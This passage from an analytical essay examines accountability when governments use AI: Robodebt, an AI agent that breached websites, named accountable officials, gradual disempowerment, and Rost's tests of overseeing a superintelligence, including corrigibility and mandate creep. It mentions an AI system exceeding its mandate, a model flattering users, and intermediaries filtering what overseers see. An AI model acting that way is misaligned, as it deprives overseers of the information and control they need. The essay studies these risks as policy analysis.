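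The delay was an ordinary human failure by people who knew about the breach and could have telephoned someone. The breach itself is closer to Matthias's responsibility gap. The government set up a taskforce to consider whether a crime had occurred, among other things (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). But Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access to data requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, and there may have been no such person in June. Someone did, however, decide to run an agent without the usual safeguards while it could reach other people's websites. Whether that was careless depends on what OpenAI knew at the time about how its agents behaved.

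In November 2026 the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review. It plans a safety regulator and compulsory reporting of such incidents, and it will consider a "failure to prevent" criminal offence (Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*). Australia has had such an offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe for its benefit, unless it can show it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A similar law for AI would let a court convict a company without finding an employee who intended the break-in. It would not apply to the Medicare breach, which Albanese described as minor. OpenAI is not expected to face penalties for that breach.

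### When there is nobody to find

On this evidence, a harm leaves no person to blame only when four conditions hold together, which is fairly unusual. The first is that nobody specified the harmful behaviour, unlike in Robodebt, where people specified averaging. The second is that reasonable testing could not have revealed the behaviour. The third is that the decision to use the system was defensible given its known risks. The fourth is that nobody had the time, information and authority to catch the mistake before it did damage.

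The responsibility gap is narrower than Matthias suggested. In 2004 a ministry might have been surprised when a learning system behaved in ways its makers had not predicted, but a ministry that buys one today knows this happens. It can expect mistakes and prepare for them, even if it cannot foresee each one.

Even a careful government knowingly accepts some harm. Suppose a ministry decides 500,000 claims a year, and its caseworkers wrongly refuse 2% of them, or 10,000. An AI system would wrongly refuse 0.5%. A minister who adopts the system knows that it will wrongly refuse about 2,500 people a year, but not which people or why. Any blame she bears is for the arrangements around the system rather than for any single refusal. It is hard to say what she has done wrong if she also provides quick appeals and has staff look for patterns in the mistakes, but easy if she closes the appeals office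 to pay for the software.

Many countries already compensate people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove that anyone was negligent. A similar fund could pay the 2,500 claimants for their losses, but Danaher's gap would remain because the fund could not give them a culprit. It would be more honest for the government to tell the claimants this than to dismiss a clerk.

It may also be impossible to identify the person responsible because nobody kept a record. Holmes relied on old legal advice and briefing papers to trace responsibility. Services Australia, which succeeded the department that ran Robodebt, has since stopped matching data under a 1990 law and adopted voluntary guidelines instead. Auditors found no documented reason or legal advice for the change, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. Someone must have made that decision, and missing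 records alone were enough to obscure who it was. Officials who discuss a policy with an AI assistant and keep only the final draft could leave even fewer records.

### Naming an official in advance

A popular remedy is to name the responsible official before anything goes wrong. Australia already requires its agencies to do this. The health department's "AI Accountable Official", for example, is its Chief Digital Information Officer, according to the transparency statements that ANU Cybernetics tracks. Naming an official saves investigators from having to search for one, and it may make her more careful. But it does not give her control over the system or knowledge of it. Without them she is a crumple zone, chosen in advance to take the blame for failures she could not prevent.

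These officials may not control very much. Under the government's policy as first published in 2024, their main duties were to implement it in their agencies and to report new high-risk uses of AI. That sounds more like compliance work than deciding whether an algorithm should assess disabled people. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, complains in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) that new automated tools in aged care and disability support leave people little capacity to override a decision. If she is right, the official nearest to the claimant cannot correct a mistake, and the one named on the website may never see it. Chaney adds that the government had still not passed the general law on automated decisions that the Royal Commission recommended.

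British bank regulation shows how the idea can work. Since 2016, each senior bank manager has had a written statement of responsibilities, and a regulator can penalise managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their own area. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for not obtaining enough assurance that the main supplier was ready. He had not written the faulty software, but he could have demanded better evidence or warned against the move.

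A ministry could write a similar statement for an AI system it buys from a supplier. The named official would answer for whether the tests were adequate, whether the supplier could change the model without permission, and whether claimants could reach a person who could reverse a decision. She would not answer for every mistake the system made.

Robodebt suggests that naming a responsible person has limited effect. The scheme always had a responsible minister, and Australian law already made the head of each department answerable for how it was run. Their names were public, yet the scheme lasted for more than four years. Requiring an official to sign a specific claim might have done more. An official who had to certify that income averaging was lawful, and attach the legal advice, would have had to attach advice that it was not, go back to the lawyers, or sign a statement she had no grounds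 to believe.

Whether a named official has real control can be tested before anything fails. She should be able to suspend the system without asking anyone's permission, and she needs staff who can examine it without relying on the supplier. She should also be able to use that power without losing her career, which is doubtful in a government like the UAE's that rates its senior officials partly on how fast they adopt AI. The most convincing evidence would be that she had already delayed or refused a system. If she cannot stop the system, the ministry should publish the name of the person who can, who will often be the minister.

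## How an AI system differs from an agency staffed by people

In an expert body staffed by people, many people handle a decision before it takes effect, and any of them may object. With an AI system, a named official who can switch it off may be the only person able to stop a bad decision. This is one of several differences that limit what the history of expert bodies can teach about AI-run governance. Some make that history too pessimistic a guide because AI systems lack certain human faults, while others make it too optimistic because human staff gave the public a protection that nobody had to design.

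### Staff who can refuse, leak or resign

In 2012 Peter Doyle resigned from the IMF after 20 years as an economist there. His resignation letter, which soon reached the press, accused the Fund of suppressing warnings about the financial crises. Other staff have changed the Fund from inside, as its chief economist did when he showed that its forecasts had underestimated the damage from austerity. An expert body cannot work without its staff, so its leaders have to keep most of them reasonably willing to cooperate.

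*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) similarly argues that a whole state serves its citizens partly because it depends on them. A government needs people to pay taxes, fight its wars and run its offices, and those people can withhold their cooperation. This gives them some power even where elections are weak, since an order to fire on a crowd fails if enough soldiers disobey. AI could remove this dependence without anybody planning to take power from the public, if ministries replaced staff with cheaper systems one job at a time.

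David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, gave a historical version of the argument in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He thinks democracy spread through competition, because countries that educated their people and let them vote grew richer and fought better than their rivals. If he is right, the competitive pressure toward democracy will weaken once AI can do the work and the fighting.

Human staff can check a minister's abuse of power by leaking improper orders. The check is unreliable, but a ministry that needs fewer people has less of it. Suppose a minister wants to delay benefit claims from districts that voted against her. If the order has to go to 400 caseworkers and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 98%. If five engineers could make the same change to an AI system, the chance would be 5%. The calculation assumes that people decide independently,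 which overstates the chance of a leak among the caseworkers, because colleagues often keep quiet together. Australia's Robodebt scheme had plenty of staff and still ran for more than four years.

Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that runs on AI to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its taxpayers. The evidence that oil harms democracy is contested. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that earlier studies had not separated oil's effect from other lasting differences between countries. They concluded, in Michael Levi's summary, that extracting resources does not make democracy less likely. Other political scientists have since reanalysed the data and found that it does. Even a settled answer would apply only loosely to AI, because an oil state still needs people to work as soldiers and clerks,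 and a government that runs on AI might not.

*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that humans in general were never in control. An individual would have almost no bargaining power if the rest of society united against her, but societies rarely do. AI systems in China and America are likewise unlikely to collude, so checks and balances should survive. This is a good answer to the fear that AI systems will conspire against people, but it is less helpful for a single benefits office, where copies of the same model can all carry out a bad instruction without conspiring.

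*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that the people who run governments and AI companies would keep their power as long as AI systems did what they wanted, so power would be concentrated rather than lost by everyone. That is probably right, but it is little comfort to people outside that small group. The notes also argue that handing decisions to well-behaved AI could be an improvement, given how flawed humans are, and that a gradual problem leaves time to fix it. But citizens need leverage to demand a fix, and the paper argues that they will be losing it during that time.

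An AI system might also refuse orders. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, on the California Law Review's website, quotes a passage instructing Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. If training can make such refusals reliable, an AI system might resist some orders more consistently than frightened clerks do. But a minister who wants obedience can look for a different model more easily than he or she can replace 400 officials. People outside the ministry would also learn of a refusal only if they could read the logs. And a company's training could block an elected government's lawful but controversial policy.

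Anyone who judges AI systems by the history of expert bodies will therefore underestimate the risk of deliberate abuse, because those bodies always needed their staff to cooperate. They will also overestimate the risk of careerism. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI systems do not build power bases or engage in corruption as officials sometimes do.

### Who owns the decision-maker

Member states own the IMF, fund it and hold its votes. They share control very unequally, but no company can rewrite its mandate. An AI system that makes decisions for a government may instead belong to a company that rents it to that government.

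Anthropic can change its models' constitution without any government's consent, whereas a single member state can block an amendment to the EU's treaties. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) points out that the 2023 version of the constitution referred to the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the new one never uses the term "human rights". The new version still covers some of the same subjects, such as privacy and equal treatment, and the change may have made little difference to the models' behaviour.

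An AI system's owner may also have different interests from its customer. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* says that Anthropic's constitution for Claude makes a real contribution to transparency, partly because it openly states that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over those of users and operators. An article on the legal website Lawfare questions the name "constitution", because a political constitution protects the ruled by limiting the ruler's power, and the article argues that Anthropic's document does not set out to do this.

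Private ownership has already kept a court from learning how an algorithm works. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and its developer treats its workings as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult it when sentencing. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reports that the court could not compel the developer to disclose how the program worked. The court instead required that judges be warned about its limitations and held that a score could not determine a sentence. Later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information.

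The precedent is too reassuring about ownership, but a government can reduce the difference by using an open-weight model, whose developer has published the files needed to run it. The government can then keep its own copy and decline updates. The Marginal Revolution post noted in early 2025 that people were already cloning DeepSeek, a Chinese model, cheaply. Customers can also change supplier if they have not become too dependent on one, whereas a country that dislikes the IMF's terms has no equivalent institution to approach.

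### A hundred offices and one model

Kulveit and colleagues count cheap copying among AI's advantages over human officials. It also changes how mistakes spread.

Suppose 100 benefit offices face the same new question, such as whether a courier for a delivery app counts as self-employed, and each has a 2% chance of getting it wrong. The expected number of offices in error is two whether they judge independently or share a model, but the errors are distributed very differently. The last column shows the result if half the offices use one model and half use another whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's.

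| | 100 independent judgements | One shared model | Two unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of offices in error | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that no office errs | 13% | 98% | 96% |
| Chance that offices disagree | 87% | 0% | 3.9% |
| Chance that all 100 err together | practically zero | 2% | 0.04% |

Suppose every welfare office in a country uses the same AI model to decide claims from couriers, and the model has a 1 in 50 chance of misjudging how the rules apply to them. Most of the time this works better than having officials in each office judge independently, because 49 times out of 50 no courier gets a wrong answer. In the remaining case, every courier in the country gets one, and no office gives a different answer that might alert somebody to the mistake. When officials judge independently, a welfare adviser may notice that the next town decides such claims differently,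 and appeal.

If the 100 offices checked each case with two models instead of one shared model, they would keep most of the consistency of a single model, and a disagreement between the two would warn them of a possible error. Suppose each model is wrong in 2% of cases. If their errors were unrelated, the models would disagree in 99% of the cases where either was wrong. But developers train real models on much of the same text, so their errors are related. If each model has a 50% chance of being wrong whenever the other is, all 100 offices fail together in 1% of cases, which is 25 times as often as with unrelated models.

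Human experts do not judge independently of one another either. Private forecasters were even more optimistic than the IMF about Greece in 2010, and central bank board members have had very similar backgrounds. A mistake in a shared AI model is also easier to repair once someone finds it, because the ministry can correct one system and rerun the old decisions. Using supranational technocracy as a precedent for AI therefore overstates the risk of inconsistent decisions, which a shared model largely removes, and understates how many people one mistake can harm.

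### Routine work and crises

The economist Jon Danielsson argued in *When artificial intelligence becomes a central banker* (2023) that an AI system has only one representation of the world, whereas the members of a committee have many and may reach a sounder decision together. He thought no current or foreseeable AI could make group decisions of that kind. Developers can now have several AI systems debate a question before answering it, but copies of one model may share the same blind spot.

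His main argument was that AI suits tasks that resemble chess, with a clear goal, fixed rules and a limited set of moves. Running payment systems and enforcing rules on individual banks come fairly close, and he thought AI would do this work better and more cheaply than people. He also thought it might overtake economists at forecasting and writing reports, because it can learn from a long record of similar work. He expected people to keep their advantage in crises that a central banker may face only once in a career, when information is scarce, experts contradict each other, and officials may have to choose their own objectives.

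Danielsson gives the example of EURISKO, an AI program of the 1980s that beat human opponents in a naval wargame by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre better. Nobody had told it that this was unacceptable, because a human admiral would know that without being told. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, add that financial crises are too rare and too different from one another to give machine learning much to learn from.

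Part of this argument is out of date. AI systems have become far better at unfamiliar problems since 2023, and they can explain their answers, though not always truthfully. A current system would probably know that an admiral should not sink his own ships. The shortage of crises remains a problem for a different reason, because it leaves a government few cases in which to test whether a system, or a person, handles them well. Danielsson replies that a ministry can ask officials in advance how they would respond to hypothetical crises and why, but a ministry can also ask an AI system the same questions thousands of times.

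His point about objectives has held up better. During a bank run, somebody has to decide how much public money to risk and whose savings to protect, and better forecasts inform that decision but don't settle it.

Two years later, Danielsson was more concerned about speed. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) argue that AI in private firms speeds up financial crises and helps those firms get around existing regulations. The remedies in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges arising from artificial intelligence* include direct links between the authorities' AI systems and those of private firms, and "triggered facilities", presumably emergency lending that starts automatically when certain conditions are met. A committee that needs a weekend to agree might act too late. But triggered lending requires officials to choose their response before they know what the crisis will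 be, which is the old problem with binding rules.

The record of human agencies is probably too pessimistic a guide to how AI systems would perform in routine central banking, where results are frequent and easy to check. It is a poor guide to whether they would do better or worse in a crisis, because no central bank has yet let an AI system manage one, and future committees may have less time to deliberate than past ones did.

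### Rost's six tests

Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, asks what happens when overseers can no longer judge the work they oversee. He imagines a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human institution, with binding authority over a limited area such as checking that states comply with a treaty. Human institutions can override it and must periodically renew its mandate, and it at least tries to do its job. Rost applies six tests to this arrangement and compares it with existing human institutions.

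| Test | Question | Human comparison | Result for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people assess the reasons for its decisions? | COMPAS | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Does it disclose, explain and face sanctions? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators, who held emergency power for up to six months | Depends on technical progress |
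| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power, even if it behaves well? | European Commission | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

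The subsidiarity test shows how such a system could gain powers beyond its original limits without breaking any rule. If the system did well in one area, legislatures might lawfully give it another, and then another. A crisis could also expand its powers if the system successfully exceeded its mandate and politicians approved this afterwards.

Central banks mostly pass the accountability test, through published minutes, hearings and the appointment of their leaders. Rost observes that each of these checks can work without the others. A bank can be secretive about its reasoning and still have to answer questions from a committee whose staff economists can see whether inflation is on target.

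The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, does less well on non-domination. National experts examine its detailed rules, the European Parliament can revoke powers it has delegated to the Commission, and courts can strike down the Commission's decisions. Critics still complain that voters have no effective way to oppose its policies. Rost argues that a superintelligence would make all of these checks ineffective at once, because the experts could not evaluate its proposals and the judges could not tell whether it had exceeded its authority.

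The arithmetic used for the 100 offices also shows why this matters. Suppose disclosure, explanation and sanction each miss one bad decision in five. If they fail independently, one bad decision in 125 gets past all three. If all three depend on the overseers' ability to judge the work, and the overseers can't judge one decision in five, then one bad decision in five gets past all three.

However, overseers do not always have to follow the reasoning. The owners of the flats can dismiss their surveyor when the roof leaks, even if they know nothing about slates. Rost accepts that sanction is the most workable of the three checks, and suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can judge it by its results. The checks are most likely to fail together when results are slow to appear or people disagree about which results are good.

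### Hidden reasoning and reasoning nobody could follow

Rost distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. Reasoning is opaque when people cannot see it, either because a company keeps it secret or because they lack the tools to read it. It is incomprehensible when people could see all of it and still not follow it. COMPAS is opaque but fairly simple. A judge's 200-page opinion is difficult to read, but a diligent reader can understand it.

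Better tools or a better contract may reduce an AI system's opacity. Rost expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible because its advantage would come from thinking in ways that people cannot. This does not follow for every task, since some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Devising a railway timetable for 3,000 trains may take extraordinary skill, but a clerk with a simple program can confirm that no two trains need the same stretch of track at once. A ten-year economic forecast cannot be checked in this way.

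For most AI decisions in government today, the worst problem is that people can't see how the system reached them. A caseworker with the file and enough time could still redo a benefit assessment, so experience with human agencies remains a fairly good guide to overseeing such decisions. But AI systems can also produce more work than overseers can check, as might happen with the UAE's thirty-two AI advisers.

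An obvious objection to Rost is that his framework assumes its conclusion. He takes his tests from democratic theory, which assumes that citizens can understand and contest power, and applies them to something he has defined as beyond human understanding. Rost replies that not everything fails the tests. Central banks largely pass on accountability, while COMPAS partly fails on legitimacy, so the framework can be used to tell good arrangements from bad ones. He adds that the failures are informative because they expose an assumption that political theorists never had to state.

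The second part of this reply is better than the first. Tests that distinguish well between human institutions may still be impossible for any superintelligence to pass. Rost also calls a capability gap "radical" once it degrades the mechanisms that work for human institutions, so those mechanisms fail by definition when the gap is radical. It is still an open question when a particular system reaches that point. A ministry could investigate this by planting 50 known mistakes among the system's decisions each year and counting how many the ministry's auditors caught. If the number fell from 45 to 20 after an upgrade, the experience of central banks would then give too much reassurance about that system.

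### Chancellors and emperors

Overseers can also lose control if somebody else chooses what they read, even if they understand all of it. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses the history of imperial China to describe how a ruler can keep formal authority while intermediaries gain control of information.

In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister to keep all executive power for himself. The paperwork was too much for any emperor, so secretaries began attaching a draft reply to each document. Only the emperor could approve a draft, but according to the dynasty's official history, he approved whatever they proposed. The Polish clerks who question fewer than 1% of a computer's recommendations are in much the same position.

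Under the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs at first carried urgent military messages and later decided which reports the emperor saw first. If news of a famine reached him after he had approved a campaign, it could not affect his decision. Niu compares the eunuchs to the software that searches documents for an AI model and passes on only those it ranks as most relevant. An official who reads the model's summary does not see the documents the software left out.

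The most famous case is that of the Qin chancellor Zhao Gao, who presented the emperor with a deer and called it a horse. Some courtiers agreed, and he later prosecuted those who had called it a deer. Niu likens this to training that rewards AI models for answers people like, which can teach them to agree with a user's mistakes. The resemblance is loose, since Zhao Gao frightened officials into contradicting the emperor, while a flattering model repeats what its user already believes. The story's main source, the historian Sima Qian, also wrote about a century later, under a dynasty that had replaced the Qin and had reason to make them look bad.

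Zhao Gao staged the test because he was planning a revolt and needed to know whether officials would obey him. Someone who controlled a ministry's AI system would have less need for such a test. But the intermediaries in all three cases were people, so staffing an agency with people does not guarantee that it will resist this kind of capture.

Niu also looks for signs of the pattern in ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024, testing whether AI failures became less likely to reach a public database of AI incidents as governments put more of their services online. In the main model, a rise of 0.1 on the UN's index of online services, which runs from 0 to 1, is associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that the database records any incident in a country that year.

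This is weak evidence. The result rests on 80 observations and misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. An alternative model meets the threshold, but uses only six countries and 48 observations. The UN publishes its index every two years, so annual data contain less information than the number of observations suggests. The database also includes failures of private companies' products, such as self-driving car crashes, which efficient public services do nothing to hide. Another test found no clear link between online services and incidents per head. Niu says that test covers only years with a recorded incident, but it uses all 80 observations, so it is unclear what it measured.

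Niu calls the exercise a "plausibility probe" and accepts that governments with better digital services may simply be safer. An administration that solves every problem and one that hides every problem both produce a clean record, which Niu calls "observational equivalence". Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm helped the tax authority wrongly accuse families of fraud, both did harm for years in highly digital states before the public took much notice. But Niu chose these cases because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often a clean record reflects good administration.

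To tell the two apart, somebody has to examine cases nobody complained about. Niu proposes that AI systems record which documents they found but left out, so that a reviewer could see, for instance, whether a benefits system regularly ignored doctors' letters. A ministry could also ask caseworkers to decide a random sample of refused claims again without seeing the system's answer. If 5% of refusals were wrong, a sample of 200 would contain about ten wrongly refused claims, even if none of those claimants had appealed.
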